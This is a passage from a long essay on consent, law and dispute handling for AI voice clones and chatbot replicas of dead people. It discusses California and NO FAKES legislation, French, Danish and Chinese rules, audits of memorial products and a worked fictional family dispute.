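As a rough illustration, suppose the survey's 59 per cent who disagreed are *R*, its 28 per cent who agreed are *C* and its 14 per cent who were neutral are *N*, with *b* at zero. A default of no is then better only if relatives gain less than about 2.3 times the effort of recording a wish, and many widows might gain far more. Iwasaki expects relatives to gain little from recreating someone who was against it, but that doesn't cover people who didn't mind either way.

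The model's weak point is its assumption that everyone who stays silent is nearly indifferent. People also stay silent because they died suddenly or nobody asked them. Some of the 480 in the earlier example would have been appalled. The count of mistakes is therefore a better guide than the model until far more people have had the chance to answer.

When someone has left no known wishes about their replica, the family should be able to keep the original recordings and play saved messages in private. The provider should immediately stop the voice clone from generating new speech, and delete it after a year unless someone finds that the person gave permission. An exception for a single event would have allowed J's eulogy if the executors had approved the text and told the audience how they made the eulogy. This exception should not apply to a persona replica, because nobody can approve its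 text in advance.

### American law on replicas of the dead

California already let the heirs of a "deceased personality" sue over unauthorised use of the person's voice or likeness on products or in advertising for 70 years after death. The law exempted plays, books, films and similar works, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* analysis. The California Legislature's *AB 1836*, which the governor approved on 17 September 2024, extended the law to digital replicas. Wolff, in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, explains that anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording needs prior consent from whoever holds the rights. Anyone who does so without consent owes $10,000 or the actual losses, whichever is greater. Exceptions include news, satire and documentaries.

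Even California's law would do little for someone like a bus mechanic, because it protects only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. It also gives control to whoever holds the rights, often the family. If a famous singer's daughter inherits his rights and licenses a new album in his voice, the album meets the statute's consent requirement, even if he had told her he didn't want one. To prevent this, he would have to restrict the rights before he died.

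The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right in their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, with an amendment replacing its text (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). The vote was unanimous (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House, and it will lapse if this Congress has not passed it by the end of its term in January 2027.

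The NO FAKES Act would make people liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms liable for hosting replicas that they know are unauthorised. The 2026 version adds an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office. The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, which might prevent states from later passing stronger rules for the dead.

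Rep. Salazar's office says that the bill extends protection to families after death. In the 2025 version, the right lasted ten years after death, and the holder could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years, by showing recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness. A film studio could easily meet that condition, but a family that honoured the dead person's request for no public use could not, and would lose its protection after ten years. Congress could fix this by also allowing renewal on the basis of a recorded refusal.

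### France, Denmark and China

The GDPR does not cover the data of the dead, but lets each European Union country make its own rules. France has done so since 2016. Anyone there can leave instructions about whether companies should keep, delete or pass on their personal data after death, and can name someone to carry them out. Accepting a company's general terms does not by itself count as giving such instructions. If Frank lived in Lyon, he could tell his provider to delete the clone, and Carol would have a legal basis for insisting on it. The instruction would not apply to a stranger who made another clone from his union speech.

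Denmark has proposed changing its copyright law to give people more control over AI imitations of themselves, according to The Quantum Record's *When a Voice Is No Longer a Person*. The draft the government published in 2025 would protect against the sharing of realistic imitations until 50 years after death. That would help against Frank's stranger if he put the clone online.

The European Union's AI Act may not require labels on replicas of dead people. It defines a deepfake partly as content that resembles "existing persons", and van Kempen and colleagues read this as excluding the dead. "Existing" could also mean real as opposed to fictional, in which case a convincing copy of a dead singer would count as a deepfake. Companies should label such copies without waiting for a court to decide.

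Chinese law relies more on relatives. Under the Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who harms that person's likeness, reputation or privacy, and the code's rules on likeness also apply to voices. The data protection law lets close relatives copy, correct or delete the dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless that person arranged otherwise. Shi and DiFranzo also list Chinese rules on synthetic media, generative AI and labelling. The synthetic media rules require services that edit faces or voices to prompt customers to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited, which a dead person cannot give.

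In France, the person's instructions come first, and relatives have limited powers if there are none. In China, relatives can act against a harmful replica even if the person never thought about one. The French approach suits the Boston patient who distrusted their son, while the Chinese approach would do more for Jennifer Crecente, who left a family but no instructions.

### Wills, end dates and "do not recreate me"

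A will is an obvious place for instructions about a voice, but it should not be the only one. Families may not read it until after the funeral, when J's eulogy would already have played. Wills dispose of property, and an online account that ends at death leaves heirs nothing to inherit. A request about how to treat a voice may not bind anybody unless a lawyer ties it to a gift or a trust. Wills often become public, so they should not contain passwords.

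Wills work better for people whose likeness is worth money. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his name and likeness to a charity and restricted their use for 25 years. This gave the charity the legal power and the duty to refuse. An ordinary person can copy part of this by naming someone to handle digital matters and leaving written instructions. In most American states, a choice made through a company's online tool for dealing with accounts after death overrides the will, which overrides the company's standard terms. The laws that set this order govern who gets access to existing files, not whether someone may build a replica.

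End dates are useful because a replica can change after the person can no longer object. Shi and DiFranzo point out that it can move to a new model, pass to other relatives or reach a larger audience. Someone who permits one speech at a memorial has set a clear limit, and the custodian can delete the clone the next day. Permission "for my family" has no such limit, since it could one day include great-grandchildren who never met the speaker. The person should also state whether heirs may renew a permission after it expires, because if they can, the end date is only a reminder. The recordings rarely need an end date.

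"Do not recreate me" is easy to remember, and Iwasaki's results suggest that most people would respect it. But it is vague, since it could forbid a persona replica, any new speech in the person's voice, or even the repair of a crackly voicemail. The Boston patient who wanted the credentials deleted but let people listen to old recordings gave a much clearer instruction. People should specify what their family may keep as well as what nobody may make, and the family should store a copy of the instruction with the recordings.

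A person's refusal also has to reach the companies that could make a replica. In a small preliminary test by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while the companion chatbot Replika agreed. A provider that wanted to respect refusals could require anyone uploading a dead person's recordings to declare what that person wanted and submit any written instructions. Some people would lie, but honest relatives would have to look for instructions.

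Frank settles the remaining lines in his record at his next review. Carol and Nina may keep and play his recordings and saved messages for as long as they like. Nobody may make new speech in his voice after he dies, and Carol is to have the clone deleted within a month. He had thought about leaving it running for Nina's wedding, but his therapist pointed out that he could write the toast now and have the clone read it while he was there to check it. He writes one that doesn't name a groom, since Nina isn't engaged.

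## Handling objections from relatives and others after death

Frank Dubiel has told his family what they may do with his voice after he dies, but they may still disagree about it. Suppose his brother Ray uploads years of his messages with Frank to a company that makes persona replicas, and soon a replica of Frank is telling garage stories on Ray's phone. Frank's daughter Nina wants it stopped and has his written refusal, but she has no account with the company, so she has to search its website for someone to write to.

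### What a relative without an account can find out

Shi and DiFranzo audited how much someone in Nina's position could learn about 93 products. They searched the web, app stores, product directories and academic papers, and stopped in April 2026, when the remaining candidates were duplicates, had no public documentation or didn't meet their criteria. The list includes 53 products for remembering people (24 of them static memorials such as tribute pages), 17 for dead pets, and 23 tools that copy a voice, likeness or personality and could later serve as a memorial.

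One researcher read each product's public pages, including its terms, help pages and prices, and coded the information in them. The researcher coded information as "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too general for a reader to work out what would happen.

| Kind of product | Thin on consent or authority | Thin on objections or redress | Thin on deletion or export |
|---|---|---|---|
| For remembering people (53) | 51 | 49 | 45 |
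| For dead pets (17) | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| Copying tools (23) | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| All products (93) | 82 | 82 | 77 |

Fifty-two of the products had a general reporting form for objections, 12 gave only an email address and 18 offered nothing. The other 11 described a clearer process for impersonation or takedown. Nina could complain through a general form, but she would not learn from it what evidence to attach, who would decide or whether the replica would keep talking in the meantime. Only 15 products clearly let customers export their material and 25 showed no export option, so a family might have to choose between keeping a replica it disliked and losing the stories in it.

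The consent figure depends more on how the researchers defined it. In 53 products, the only check on whether the represented person had agreed was the uploader's word, and in another 12 it was unclear whether there was a check, which makes 65. The total reaches 82 when the audit also counts whether the pages deal with family disagreements. Those 82 include all 24 static memorials, which mostly don't attribute new statements to anyone. Without them, the share is still 58 of 69, or 84 per cent.

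The study had one primary coder, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. Shi and DiFranzo checked their results by dropping the 20 products they were least sure about, which left similar proportions: 64 of the remaining 73 were thin on consent, 62 on objections and 58 on deletion or export. They searched mainly in English, and they did not open accounts, send complaints or try to delete anything. A company with excellent private procedures could therefore count as thin, and a company that ignores complaints could rate well because its public page is well written. They reply that relatives usually see only the public pages. That is fair, but it doesn't tell Nina which companies would help her. They suggest a follow-up study that sends providers standard complaints and records the results.

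### Four replicas and who could object to them

Shi and DiFranzo also compared four well-known cases.

| Represented person | Who authorised the replica | What it drew on | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Vlahos ("Dadbot") | John, by taking part before he died | About 12 hours of interviews, arranged as scripted replies and recordings | Relatives, by asking the son who built it |
| Michael Bommer | Bommer himself | Recorded phrases, answers about his life and several language models | His wife, who was to inherit control |
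| Jessica Pereira | Her fiancé, with no known permission from her | Her old messages, a short description and a language model | Her family, once he told them |
| Qiao Renliang | A stranger, without asking the family | Material about a public figure, including his cloned voice | His father, after the videos were public |

James Vlahos built Dadbot when his father, John, had advanced lung cancer. In Longreads' *A Son's Ambitious Plans to Give His Father Everlasting Artificial Life* (2017), James's mother tries it and gets her husband's usual lecture on the grammar of "to be", which she had heard "a million times". James told NPR, in an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2017), that he checked on it about once a week. The interviews with John make it fairly clear where Dadbot's words came from. But the public accounts mention no rule about who inherits Dadbot or whether James may rewrite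 it, so a relative who disliked it would have had to persuade him.

Bommer made his replica because his wife, Anett, said she would miss being able to ask him questions. Grieshaber and Hadero (2024), in *Mourners can now speak to AI versions of dead friends and relatives*, report that he told her to think of it as something in a drawer that she could take out if she needed it. She thought she was more likely to sit on the sofa with a glass of wine and one of his old sweaters. According to a German newspaper, the replica would belong to her and she could delete it. Most families have no such clear arrangement. The chief executive of Eternos described the rights as an asset that customers can pass on, but it would be less clear who controlled the replica if three children inherited them.

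Joshua Barbeau built a text replica of Jessica Pereira almost eight years after she died at 23, using the website Project December. *The Simulation of Jessica* (Fagone, 2021) reports that he told her family only when a newspaper wanted to interview him. They agreed to the interview, and her mother and her youngest sister, Michaela, were glad if the chats had comforted him. The middle sister, Amanda, doubted that this was a healthy way to cope and asked whether he would have to grieve again if the software disappeared. The replica had also referred to Michaela as "our daughter". Nobody asked Barbeau to stop, but the family could not comment until most of the conversations had taken place.

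Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor, took his own life in 2016. A stranger made a video in which a clone of his voice told his fans and parents that he was "not really gone". According to the South China Morning Post's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger's digital version of late son*, his father demanded on 16 March 2024 that all such videos be taken down. The maker removed the celebrity videos from the account that day but went on selling "relative resurrection" videos for 588 yuan (US$83) each. Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI* reports that similar videos were still common on a short-video platform. The family of another singer, Coco Lee, had a lawyer demand removal within seven days, according to Asia News Network's *AI 'resurrection' of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns*.

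Barbeau's replica could upset only the people who knew about it, but a public video, even a well-meant one, can upset relatives who never chose to watch it. In 2026 a tribute video reunited two dead Argentine television personalities, Jorge Guinzburg and Ernestina Pais. Guinzburg's daughter Malena found it distressing, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Causes Emotional Distress to Family Member* (2026).

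### Experts and stars

When people consult a replica of a dead expert, others besides the expert's family can have reason to complain. *His Name, Their Judgment* analyses 115 posts and more than 900 comments on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about unofficial replicas of Zhang Xuefeng, who advised families on university admissions and died on 24 March 2026. Users wanted his opinion on choices he had never seen. In one post, an older sibling combined a Zhang replica with a coding agent and nearly 600 pages of purchased admissions records. The family discovered courses it hadn't considered, but the sibling also found errors in the data and left the final choice to the student. Elsewhere, a seller promised individual consultations with "Zhang" at home but claimed to "only provide installation services."

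Admissions rules change, and one commenter expected the replica's expertise to last only "one or two years". A developer proposed to keep it current by collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. The advice might well improve, but it would be other people's advice under his name. Permission to use his name and the quality of the advice are separate issues, so the paper proposes one route for legitimate representatives to challenge the replica and another for users to get help from a named reviewer. It acknowledges that makers of free replicas may be unable to pay for a reviewer. China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on 7 September 2026 that helps with the first route, since it covers AI misuse of dead people's identities and what providers must do after a complaint.

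Using an expert's face to sell something is harder to defend. A Chinese tea company made an AI video of the dead tea expert Zhang Tianfu endorsing its products, and his family threatened legal action, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025).

A company can avoid disputes over whether it may sell a dead person's voice by making an agreement with the estate, which gives it a single answer even if the heirs disagree. In July 2024, ElevenLabs announced that its reading app would offer the voice of Judy Garland, who died in 1969, under an agreement with her estate. Garland's daughter Liza Minnelli welcomed it. The voice is a clone that can read any text a customer loads into the app, such as personal emails, and the estate can't know how Garland would have felt about that.

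A clone made for a patient could also become a commercial asset. The actor Eric Dane, who had ALS and died in February 2026, worked with ElevenLabs on a synthetic voice in his last weeks, according to Film News' *Rebecca Gayheart reveals Eric Dane became emotional hearing restored voice*. A patient with a well-known voice should state in writing whether the heirs may license the clone, because agreeing to its use in a speech device doesn't settle that question.

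### Shared authority or the dead person's instructions

Shi and DiFranzo argue that one-time consent can't govern a replica permanently. They propose "relational authority", in which authority is spread among people, records, providers and audiences and must stay traceable as these change. John Vlahos agreed to Dadbot, for example, but a later owner could move it to a different model, add letters from his wife or put it online. Each change could affect somebody who had no part in the original agreement.

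Other scholars put the dead person's instructions first. In 2023, Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey proposed an enforceable "do not bot me" clause. This approach is attractive because the dead person has only a document to rely on against surviving relatives who can argue their case and make money from a replica. If everyone has some authority, the most persistent relative may get their way.

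A refusal settles more than a permission does, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. If Frank refuses any replica, Ray and Nina have nothing to negotiate. If he permits one, he removes only his own objection. He can't permit the use of Nina's messages, oblige her to listen, or approve a model that doesn't exist yet. Relational authority is therefore most useful when the person gave permission or left no instructions. It would do harm if a provider treated a clear refusal as one view among several, and Shi and DiFranzo don't rank the claims in a way that would prevent this.

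One proposal distinguishes standing, which requires the provider to examine an objection, from a veto, which requires the provider to grant it. People could have standing if the replica uses their data, their likeness or records they shared with the dead person, if they have a family or estate role, or if they have encountered the replica directly. The provider would have to receive the objection, preserve the disputed material, identify who had authorised the replica and explain its decision.

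Giving everyone a veto would end many replicas that most of the family wanted. If each of *n* relatives objects with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If any relative could veto a replica, and each of eight relatives had a 10 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one veto would be 57 per cent. Relatives often share opinions, which would lower the figure, but a single estranged cousin could still block the replica. If relatives have no standing to object, whoever holds the account always wins. Giving them standing, but not a veto, lets a provider choose a remedy that fits the complaint, such as removing one photograph, stopping new speech or keeping the replica away from someone who doesn't want to hear it.

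The remedy should also depend on whether the replica is public or private. A platform can hide a public video at once while it investigates, because the maker loses little by waiting and the family may be hurt again with every viewing. Cutting off a widow's private replica because a distant relative objects could hurt her badly, so the provider should first pause only the disputed part.

### What is known about bereaved users

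People in these disputes are likely to claim that a replica is helping someone grieve or stopping them from recovering. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a replica of a dead person for at least a month. Some valued a private place to grieve after friends had told them to move on. One woman felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. The replica seemed to forgive her, and she felt much better, although she knew it wasn't real. Another user compared her replica to a crutch.

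Users also shaped their replicas. One left out family secrets, and another corrected hers by telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Over time, many of the replicas became kinder than the people they imitated, and new "memories" made with the software began to blur with real ones. A brother who remembered the same father differently might not recognise the replica, and he could reasonably object to it even if it comforted his sister.

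Li and Lan recruited people on social media platforms where users discuss digital mourning, and excluded anyone who had given up within a month. Half the participants had lost a grandparent, and none had lost a spouse or child, so the study is a poor guide to how Carol would react. Seventeen of the 26 used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, at least some of the time, and a relative who objected to a replica made with Doubao would have no memorial company to complain to.

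Interviews can't show how the same people would have felt without a replica. Barbeau felt calmer over the following months and gave the replica some of the credit, but after eight years the grief might have eased anyway. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a four-week study that measured outcomes. The heaviest chatbot users finished lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. However, the study covered general chatbot use and did not measure grief, and some of the heaviest users had socialised little to begin with.

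A randomised trial would give better evidence, and researchers already run them on other online help for the bereaved. *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* (Welzel, Pabst and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 177 people aged 60 or over with prolonged grief symptoms were randomly assigned to a web-based self-help programme or an active control group. The programme contained no replica, and there seems to be no published randomised trial of replicas of the dead. Until one exists, a provider should not tell Nina that the replica is helping Ray to heal, and Nina can't assume that it is harming him. She would learn more by asking Ray how he is sleeping and whether he still sees his friends.

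### Asking the recipient and retiring the replica

A person can consent to a replica that the family doesn't want. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) presents a hypothetical case in which a dying man, Henry, secretly makes one for his two adult children. His son Simon ignores the invitation and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the replica. His daughter Rebecca finds it comforting at first and then exhausting. They ask the company to deactivate it, but it refuses because Henry paid for 20 years in advance.

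Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which both the represented person and the people meant to talk to the replica must agree. Companies would ask recipients before introducing them to the replica, send no reminders outside the service and let them leave at any time. Only adults could use replicas of the dead. Companies would keep these replicas off social media, except those of historical public figures, so that nobody came across a replica of a dead parent by accident. Under these rules, Simon could decline without proving that the messages had harmed him.

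Mutual consent doesn't settle what should happen if Rebecca wants to keep talking to the replica and Simon doesn't. The company could block all contact with Simon and leave Rebecca's access unchanged. To stop her, Simon would need a reason beyond his own refusal to take part, such as the replica discussing him or using his letters.

The proposals are weaker on the represented person's consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject a ban on recreating relatives, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead ask the person uploading the data questions such as whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. These questions may make an honest relative reconsider, but a determined one can ignore them. If companies asked for any written instructions the dead person left, as the previous section suggested, a relative would at least have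 to lie to conceal them.

They also want companies to "retire" replicas respectfully, either on request or after a long period without use. They mention Google's inactive account policy, which allows at least two years of inactivity. In another of their scenarios, a woman can delete her account but not the replica of her grandmother, which has begun to advertise food deliveries. A retirement option would have let her shut the replica down and say goodbye.

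Automatic retirement could remove a replica that a relative still wants. Bommer expected his replica to sit unused, and Anett might not open it for three years. A company should therefore write to her before it deletes anything, offer her the recordings and wait for an answer. If she doesn't reply, the company could switch the replica off and keep the files for a further fixed period.

### A dispute between a brother and sister

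Dolores Pruitt, a fictional retired postal clerk, recorded 40 stories with a memorial company for an AI replica of herself and signed a statement that her children and grandchildren could "ask it about my stories". After her death, her son Glenn, who holds the account, uploads 1,900 messages from the family group chat and switches on free generation, which lets the replica go beyond her recordings. His son asks the replica why Aunt Marcy wasn't around when Grandma was ill. It answers in Dolores's voice, "Marcy never came to see me." The boy plays the answer to Marcy.

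**Complaint.** Marcy has no account, so she uses a public form to ask the company to delete the replica. She attaches her nephew's recording and proof that Dolores was her mother. The company accepts that she has standing because she is Dolores's daughter, roughly 600 of the uploaded messages are hers, and the disputed answer is about her.

That day, the company pauses the replica's ability to compose new speech but keeps the 40 stories available to the grandchildren. It locks the disputed answer and its sources so that neither Glenn nor Marcy can delete them, and tells Glenn why. The pause lasts 21 days unless the reviewer extends it and gives them both a reason. Without a limit, Marcy could win by prolonging the dispute.

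A reviewer with no role in sales compares Dolores's signed statement with the list of sources and the log of the answer. The closest source is a message Dolores sent in May 2020: "Haven't seen Marcy in weeks, stupid virus." The model had turned a complaint about the pandemic into a complaint about her daughter. The reviewer shows Marcy this message and the answer, but not Glenn's other conversations with the replica, including several at two in the morning in the week after the funeral.

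The reviewer finds that Dolores gave permission for her stories, but not for the group chat or for new remarks about living relatives. The company removes the chat and permanently stops the software from generating new remarks. When somebody asks a question, the software now plays the closest recorded story or nothing. The reviewer rejects Marcy's request to delete everything because Dolores wanted her grandchildren to have the stories. Glenn and Marcy each get written reasons and have 14 days to appeal to a different reviewer.

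If Dolores had refused any replica, the company would have had to end the new speech whatever Glenn wanted. A review like this could take several hours of staff time, a lot for a service such as Project December, which charged $10 for a simulated conversation in 2024. Small companies could share an independent reviewer, funded by a fee on each new replica.

Glenn and Marcy both download the 40 stories as ordinary audio files, each with its date and original question. Glenn also gets a copy of his own conversations. After the appeal period ends, the company deletes the group chat and the disputed answer.

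Two years later, nobody has opened the replica for months, and the company writes to ask what the family wants. Glenn isn't ready to decide, so the company waits. The following spring, he and Marcy meet on Dolores's birthday and play the story about the dog that ate a bag of registered mail, which Marcy keeps on her phone. They then ask the company to delete the replica. The company cancels the subscription and confirms the deletion to both of them in writing.
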